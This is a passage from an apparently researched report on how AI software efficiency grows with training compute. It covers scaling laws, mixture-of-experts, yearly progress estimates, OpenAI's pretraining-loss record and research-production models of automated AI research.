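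A larger replication would help a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on the result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They say the paper shows "conclusively" that treating software gains as independent of scale is a mistake, but they take its measurements as given rather than replicating them. Relying on those measurements seems fair as evidence that the effect exists, since it is clear within the measured range and survives every variation the researchers tried, but not as support for the figure of 3,360.

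The slope of 0.39 is also easy to misuse in forecasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers, all built in the same way. Their software efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. A forecaster who starts from a scaling curve for modern Transformers and adds 0.39 orders of magnitude of software efficiency for every order of magnitude of compute would therefore count the benefit twice.

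### A better rule for dividing compute

The change worth 3.7-fold in that total was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, and it required no new architecture. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. The 2020 scaling-law paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, published in 2022, increases both about threefold.

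*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the cost of the older rule by putting both allocations into Chinchilla's fitted formula:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

Under Kaplan's rule, $N$ grows so fast that the first term soon becomes negligible, while the second falls slowly because the model is trained on too little text. The gain from switching rules is almost nothing at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 3.4-fold at $10^{22}$ and about 18-fold at $10^{24}$. The gain doesn't follow the simple formula above, because the loss under Kaplan's rule is a sum of two power laws, but its slope approaches about 0.5 at very large scales.

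Later studies traced the mistake to the small size of the original runs, to parameters left out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, suggests that the correction took two years because the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

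These gains are calculated on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The case also resembles the required software of the previous section, since correcting the rule could equally count as keeping the run on its curve.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its experts, so it can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, whereas a "dense" model uses all of its parameters on every token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain in its totals, based on a handful of earlier comparisons. Newer studies contradict both the twofold figure and the claim that the gain is constant.

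Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They compared mixture-of-experts and dense models on budgets of $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, setting the learning rate, batch size and amount of text by rules fitted separately for each type. The models that activated the smallest share of their experts did best, and the advantage over dense models grew with compute for every design they tested. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, their fitted law predicts a gain of about sevenfold at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The coefficients imply that this gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, a slope of 0.10.

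Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion per token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. This supports a sevenfold gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute still comes from the smaller runs. The test also gave both models the same amount of text, even though the study had found that mixture-of-experts models do best with more text and a smaller active size than dense ones.

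Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the gap widens as models and budgets grow. But Forethought reads their results as a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, several times what Tian and colleagues' law gives at that scale.

However, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes a 2022 study that found diminishing returns from routing as models grew. That study used fixed datasets, which may explain the result, because many more parameters are of little use without more text. A reader commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the paper, similarly argued that comparisons underestimate mixture-of-experts models unless each type of model gets its own best amount of text. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts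 Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a constant gain. It derives the same exponents as for dense models when it counts only active parameters, and sets out when extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law.

The experiments that tuned both types of model carefully deserve more weight, and they suggest that the gain grows slowly with compute. The disagreement may also be partly about dates, since the twofold figure describes designs up to 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that more recent recipes could depend on scale.

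The effects vary widely in size. The table shows how much each gain grows when compute rises tenfold and the method stays the same.

| Newer method and reference | Growth in the gain per tenfold compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM | 2.4× | Fits to runs of about $10^{16}$ to $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP |
| Modern over Retro Transformer | 1.1× | Same fits |
| Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's | 2.2× | Calculation from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP |
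| Mixture-of-experts over dense model | 1.3× | Fits to runs of $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP |

Almost every developer adopted the Transformer and dropped Kaplan's rule years ago. Of the methods here, only mixture-of-experts would still show extra software progress as runs grow when compared with a dense Transformer, which remains a common reference. A hundredfold increase in compute would raise that progress by a factor of only about 1.6.

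### Does finding these methods take large runs?

An algorithm that saves more compute at large scale can still be visibly better at small scale. If it looks useless in small runs, it is much harder to discover without large ones.

Josephson classed an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" in larger runs, and as compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts performance, until compute is high. His team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention) together cut the compute needed for training about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, the memory-saving technique from the previous section, did not reduce training compute. Josephson contrasts the 3.5-fold saving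 with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from compute-dependent advances, chiefly the Transformer, and guesses that such advances account for perhaps 99% of historical gains.

The Transformer doesn't seem to fit Josephson's definition of a compute-dependent advance. It already reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold in the tiny models of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and its advantage then accelerated with scale, which is how he describes a compute-independent advance. His figures of 10- to 50-fold also come from the literature, because his team didn't test the methods at several scales. His work supports the view that the biggest gains became much bigger with scale, but it is weaker evidence that researchers needed large runs to find them.

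Josephson reports a related objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are truly at the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" experiments have grown. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small for a leading company, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier, and it may be enough to show which methods will work well.

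His own example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, fits that reply. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek achieved this with methods, including mixture-of-experts, that Josephson says work best at scale. A developer with a tenth of the compute could evidently still develop and use them.

### Reinforcement learning

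All the measurements so far concern pretraining loss, but much of the recent improvement in AI systems has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Forethought thinks this kind of training likely also works better at scale, but says nobody has conclusive evidence.

The advantage of reinforcement learning is likely to grow with compute, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model will solve only about 1.6% of problems at least once. If a larger model has a 10% chance per attempt, it will solve about 81%, so the same algorithm gets useful feedback from about fifty times as many problems.

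Forethought also points to several studies in which small models trained this way levelled off far below larger ones. A compute-equivalent gain may then not exist at the larger models' level of performance, because no amount of further training would get the small model there. Researchers would also need to specify which compute is growing. A developer can enlarge the model before reinforcement learning starts, or do more reinforcement learning on the same model, and the two might have quite different effects.

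An experiment to settle this would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages, each of which affects the result. Forethought argues that much of reinforcement learning's value lies in tasks unlike those the model trained on. There is no agreed way to measure that value.

We don't know whether the slopes measured for loss carry over to what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and its main estimate assumes that better software raises the score by the same amount at every training budget. It also describes the alternative, in which better software makes the score rise faster as compute grows, but leaves testing this to future work.

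### Did scale create these gains, or did developers look for them there?

Suppose the biggest advances did favour large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula $\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With compute fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until $A$ reaches $T$, where capability is $T^2$. After that, better algorithms can raise capability further only if the developer adds compute.

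But they also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Companies were scaling up, so they had much more reason to look for methods that worked well in large runs than for methods that helped only in small ones. They would also have dropped methods that stopped helping as runs grew, like some of those OpenAI tried before GPT-4.5. The methods that remained would tend to be scale-dependent even if many others exist. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might look for ways to make better use of runs of that size.

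Progress at a fixed level of performance gives this some support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is far more than the improvement from the Retro to the modern Transformer, and it didn't require larger runs. However, some of the speed-up may come from using chips more efficiently, which reduces training time but not FLOP.

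OpenAI paid about 43,000 dollars to train GPT-2, while nanochat, a recent small model, cost 73 dollars to train and matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations for particular hardware and 8-fold from better data. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, offers these figures as plausible guesses.

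If the guesses are roughly right, the largest contribution came from data, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* didn't test and left out of its main total. The post also lists the later stages of training and methods for handling long texts among the advances the paper doesn't capture. Software progress at a fixed scale may therefore have been much faster than the architecture experiments suggest, and it could speed up further if developers had no larger runs to prepare for.

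## How much software progress has come with each tenfold increase in compute

Almost all published estimates of software progress are yearly rates, which have to be compared with the yearly growth of training compute to give a software ratio. Estimates from 2025 mostly put that growth at between four- and fivefold a year for the largest language models, so 4.5 is a reasonable middle value. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, then:

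$$\text{software ratio} = \frac{\log_{10} 3}{\log_{10} 4.5} = \frac{0.48}{0.65} = 0.73$$

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the ratio is 1.5. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute takes about 18 months to grow tenfold, so the ratio measures software progress over 18 months. That progress is 5.4-fold if software efficiency grows threefold a year, and 34-fold if it grows tenfold a year.

A ratio calculated this way depends on how fast compute and software each happen to grow over time as much as on any link between them. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year while software kept improving tenfold a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take 3.3 years. The ratio would rise to 3.3, even though larger runs would require no more software progress than before.

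### Two ways to estimate the yearly rate

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and measure how fast the training compute they needed fell. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates in his Epoch AI essay, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Aaron Scher used it in 2025 and found that the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. His overall guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

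Each line is based on only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. A fivefold reduction in compute each month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Taking the median of many lines reduces the effect of such cases, but it can't make up for the shortage of models with both known training compute and a comparable score.

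The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. The best-known early example is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study whose estimate the work on LSTMs and Transformers set out to explain. It used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of mostly newspaper text. It took the usual scaling law and let the value of each parameter and each token grow exponentially with the year $Y$:

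$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the rates of progress in using parameters and data, and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The two rates add together because training compute is proportional to $N \times D$. For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 14 months and the effective amount of data every 21 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. This is also the study's central estimate, equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain each year, which Ho rounds to three.

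The study tried around 90 versions of this model and tested each on data held out of the fit. A few versions let the scaling exponents vary instead of assuming that progress multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factor at every scale. These versions predicted the held-out data nearly as well as the preferred version did. The data therefore provide little evidence on whether software saves more compute in larger runs. We would need to know this to separate new inventions from the growing advantage of old ones.

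Ho's later work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress using its combined benchmark score instead of loss. Its main approach gave sixfold progress a year, a simple regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models gave about tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, also includes an estimate of threefold progress a year.

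The table converts these rates into software ratios at a compute growth of 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Interval | Software ratio | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 0.73 | 0.27 to 2.8 |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 2.0 | 0.46 to 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), main approach | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) | 1.2 | 0.46 to 2.6 |
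| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | 0.73 | 0.46 to 2.5 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 1.5 | 0.46 to 2.6 |

Ho recalculated the interval in the first row with newer data, so it is wider than the original paper's, which corresponds to about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year. Ho says his own best guess of tenfold might change from one day to the next. It is meant to cover all of training, whereas the 2024 study covered only pretraining and the other three mostly covered pretraining. Compute for later training stages is rarely public, so researchers can't estimate progress there in the same way.

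The ratio depends less on the assumed growth in compute than on the software estimate, at least across the industry. Ho's best guess gives a ratio of 1.7 if compute grows fourfold a year and 1.4 if it grows fivefold. Individual companies can differ more. OpenAI took almost two years to increase training compute roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If its software improved tenfold a year over that time, its ratio was close to 2.

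### Better software at better-funded companies

Compute and software have both improved steadily, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. If every AI model used exactly the compute that the trend predicts for its release date, a statistical model could double the estimated effect of compute, reduce that of software to match, and fit the data equally well. The estimates therefore depend on exceptions, such as small models released late. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that these exceptions are enough in principle, because a later model that does no better with the same compute would be evidence against software progress. The commenter added that the results are still very noisy because date and compute are so closely linked.

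Whitfill makes a more damaging criticism, which is that Ho modelled software quality as depending only on the date, as if every company had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. That assumption is clearly false, and Whitfill argues, according to Ho's essay, that it could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that applied to an estimate of sixfold a year, the true figure would be about 1.2-fold, and the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.13.

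A simple example shows how the bias works. Suppose that a company with ten times as much compute as its contemporaries also has software that is $10^k$ times better. A model that assumes equal software will credit the whole difference between the companies to compute. If the true ratio along the industry trend is $R$, the estimated ratio will be:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - k}{1 + k}$$

If companies with ten times the compute have software about three times better ($k = 0.5$), a true ratio of 1.6 will look like 0.73, so software that improves 11-fold a year will seem to improve only threefold. If companies with less compute instead work harder on efficiency, so that software is twice as good at a tenth of the compute ($k = -0.3$), true progress of about threefold a year will look like tenfold. Biases of this size could explain the difference between the lowest and highest central estimates in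 the table, even with no disagreement about the data.

Differences in training efficiency between companies can be large. The AI company Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. At tenfold progress a year, a 50-fold gap equals about 20 months of software progress, yet both recipes date from 2026. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Magic's advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 47-fold on private code but 15-fold on reasoning about mathematics problems.

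In an older comparison, from another comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using roughly a tenth of their compute. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that DeepMind may have had better data. Gopher's training set contained 2.1 terabytes of books, while the one used for the other two families contained about 100 gigabytes of books.

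Richer companies, which have better software, can hire better researchers and buy better data as well as run larger models. A government that allowed larger runs but stopped the research would preserve only one of these advantages, so a ratio based on comparisons between companies would be a misleading guide to the policy's effects even if it were accurate.

### What the gains consist of

At tenfold progress a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could account for this, because the two models don't look that different. He thinks better data explains much of the progress, along with the scale-dependent algorithms described in the previous section.

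Ho thinks the best argument for this comes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on raw web text and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text chosen to suit the tasks they care about. They have also spent heavily on it. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars in 2025. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, as an example of how much good data can improve a small model.

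Patel and Han's experiment found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models between 2019 and 2025. This supports Millidge on how the gains divide between data and models, but not on how fast progress has been. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is below the low end of Ho's 80% interval. Patel and Han had only public text, so companies with private data have probably done better.

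The experiment also held training compute at $10^{19}$ FLOP for every year's recipe, so the 44-fold gain didn't depend on making the final run larger. Compute may still have helped to produce the data, since people now use language models to filter and write text.

Distillation is harder to account for, because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger teacher model, and this affects both methods. The models that reach a fixed score with the least compute are the most likely to have had a larger teacher, which makes the lines on the graph steeper. In a statistical model, distilled models make training with little compute look unusually efficient, as in the earlier example with negative $k$. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so Ho doesn't think distillation and synthetic data can explain all of the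 measured progress.

Byrnes is more sceptical of the high rates. He divides progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, he thinks these have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let models handle long texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular hardware and training setups. These may save a lot compared with a careless first version, but they run into limits, since no chip can be more than 100% busy.
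- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes such as reinforcement learning, image input and tools, which he doesn't think efficiency describes well.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software progress of 30% a year gives a ratio of only 0.17. Byrnes argues that the steady supply of better learning algorithms most people imagine when they hear "algorithmic progress" has been a small part of total software progress. He isn't claiming that the total is this slow.

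Byrnes also thinks some high estimates count the same gain twice. One high estimate came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that software progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips when its existing ones are busy 60% of the time. Communication problems between the chips cut this to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call the repair a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but outsiders will record it as growth in compute, as with better fault tolerance. Multiplying the growth rates of software and compute then counts the repair twice.

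One commenter's figures suggest that larger training runs require a lot of software work just to maintain efficiency. Google's PaLM training run achieved 46% of its chips' theoretical speed in 2022, compared with 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Clusters grew a great deal over those years, so engineers must have done much work to keep the share roughly where it was. The historical ratio leaves out this work, even though larger runs needed it, and includes a lot of progress that they didn't need.

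The same commenter objected that Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms relies on a paper that tested only a handful of techniques. Recent Chinese models use many others, including Muon, a newer way of updating parameters that may provide a factor of two by itself. Byrnes incorporated some of this feedback when he rewrote the post, raising his guess from a factor between three and five to the factor of ten given above. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it. Ho's table includes one such estimate, a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Including that gain would raise the ratio considerably for the years when developers adopted the technique, but it is little evidence of how often to expect another.

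### When training compute stalled

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was more capable. Software improved while compute fell, so the software ratio between the two models is negative. This comparison helps test whether larger training runs are the main source of software progress, because if they were, software progress should have slowed when training runs stopped growing.

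Other evidence also supports this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up in April 2024. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. Ho thinks better data explains recent gains at nearly constant training compute more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

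This is fairly strong evidence that software can improve quickly without larger training runs, but much weaker evidence that it can improve without more compute of any kind. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute that outsiders can't measure, and companies also had more chips for experiments than before.

The timing also suggests that companies adopted one big change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts still being updated in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its speedup. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups could mark the start of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, averaging over those years makes a single jump look like a steady rate, and the companies' software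 was on different paths for more than a year, contrary to what the statistical models assume.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki gave the loss of the company's base models on text kept out of training. Base models are models that have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning. The post calls this loss log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better.

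According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

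METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted the lines that show loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. As Cotra and Denain explain, the data cover 13 models, the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the fitted slope changes in February 2026. The early line falls by only 0.022 a year, but progress in that period was uneven. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, more than the line falls in three years, so there must have been very little progress for a long time afterwards.

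Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in loss, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone who estimated software progress from loss alone would have found almost none between them.

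Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a sense of how much a loss-based estimate misses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, about half of recent progress would not appear in a record like OpenAI's.

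#### Why the loss began to fall faster

Loss has fallen quickly since February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems could explain this without a sudden acceleration in software. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the problems solved, the company could also use the compute it had accumulated to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation.

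On this account, researchers made much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, but it only became visible in 2026. A software ratio for 2026 alone would therefore count three years of research as one. A ratio for the whole period from GPT-4 onwards would avoid this, but would also include years in which OpenAI's researchers were busy while its pretraining runs mostly weren't growing.

Some of the change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokeniser cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. That could hide progress in the earlier years. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little test text. And because the test text is code, training on more code could lower this loss without improving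 the model as much elsewhere.

Capability scores show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a reason that METR researchers suggested in December. Models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with a better base might gain less from long reasoning than its predecessor did. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

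#### From loss to a ratio

To get a software ratio from these data, we would first have to convert the fall in loss into growth in effective compute. This requires the scaling exponent and the irreducible loss for OpenAI's test text, and neither is public. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Suppose that the exponent is 0.1, close to the one fitted for modern Transformers in the previous section. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then implies very different amounts of progress, depending on the floor:

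| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 95× |
| 0.6 | 740× |

If the measurements are sound, the conversion shows that the recent acceleration is large. Under a fixed scaling law, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one. For the loss to fall seven times faster from a lower starting point, the logarithm of effective compute must therefore grow more than seven times faster.

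We would then need to know how much of that growth was physical compute. In the middle row of the table, if the later model used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, software supplied a factor of 9.5 and the ratio is 0.98. If it used 30 times as much, software supplied a factor of 3.2 and the ratio is 0.34. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show how much physical compute grew, but not how much of the software progress the larger run had needed.

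## How simulations produce software progress from compute and research

Historical data don't show how much compute and research each contributed to software progress, so forecasters have to assume a mechanism and simulate it. Almost all of them use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

### The research production equation

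Let $S$ be software efficiency and $R$ the research input. The growth rate of software, $g_S$, is then

$$g_S = A\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

$R$ can stand for the number of researchers, *experiment compute* (the compute they use to test ideas) or a combination of the two. $A$ is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the research input makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.8$, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research input by 43%.

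Software can grow steadily only if research input grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate $g_S$ itself changes at the proportional rate $\lambda g_R - \beta g_S$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input. Setting this to zero gives

$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R$$

If research input consists only of experiment compute, and experiment compute grows in step with training compute, then the software ratio equals $\lambda/\beta$.

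The example values give a ratio of 0.75. If a company increases both kinds of compute tenfold, $R^{\lambda}$ rises fourfold. Software efficiency rises 5.6-fold, which makes further progress four times as hard, so software keeps growing at the same rate. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software efficiency grows about 3.1-fold a year, close to the lower historical estimates.

Training compute doesn't appear in the equation. If the company keeps enlarging its training runs but freezes experiment compute, research continues at a constant level and gradually yields less. If software efficiency initially grows at a rate of $g_0$, then after $t$ years it is $(1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$ times its initial level. In the example, it grows 2.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold over three years, instead of about 30-fold. Training compute grows 91-fold over the same three years, so the software ratio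 drops from 0.75 to 0.36 and would keep dropping.

### Returns to research

The quantity $\lambda/\beta$ is also known as the *returns to software research*, or $r$. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

The value of $r$ is especially important once AI systems do the research themselves. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, $R$ grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to $S^{\lambda - \beta}$. If $r$ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down.

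When software grows steadily, $r$ is its growth rate divided by that of research input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for OpenAI from late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research input and staff one third, which is roughly how AI companies divide their research spending. This gives an $r$ of about 0.95. They also tried measuring research input by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from this work, across three fields of AI.

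An $r$ calculated this way is largely the historical software ratio with a different denominator. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI imply a ratio of 0.85, of which the equation attributes 0.64 to experiment compute and 0.21 to the larger staff. A company that increased its compute tenfold without hiring anyone would then improve its software 4.4-fold, compared with sevenfold if its staff also grew as in the past. But nobody has observed how much compute contributed, and the split is inferred from spending shares by assuming that companies in a competitive market spend money where it is most productive.

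Ho and Whitfill distrust their measures of research input too, since neither properly captures the ideas that companies borrow from universities and other fields of AI. They also doubt that the equation applies to an intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for an economy in which research grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Under the equation, infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time to run.

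AI systems currently do only part of the research, so the condition $r > 1$ doesn't yet apply directly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, in the present situation, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. They think the figure has been rising.

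### Larger training runs that automate research

Tom Davidson built an influential early simulation of this kind, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The user enters the gap in effective compute between these two levels, the growth of investment, and the returns to research on both software and hardware. For each year, the model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.

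In this model, compute improves software mainly through automation. As the largest training run grows, AI takes over more research tasks. This speeds up software and hardware progress, which gives the next run even more effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Going from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years in the model if only humans do the research, and about 5 if AI helps. When he varied all the inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

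The simulations therefore don't give a single software ratio. A tenfold larger training run might have little effect on software if AI still does little research, but a large effect if the run produces a model that can take over most of the remaining tasks.

### Compute for experiments

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, takes the opposite approach and leaves labour out of the main model. Research input is experiment compute alone, so compute growth determines software growth. The time horizon, $Y$, depends on effective compute. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate $g_C$, then

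$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

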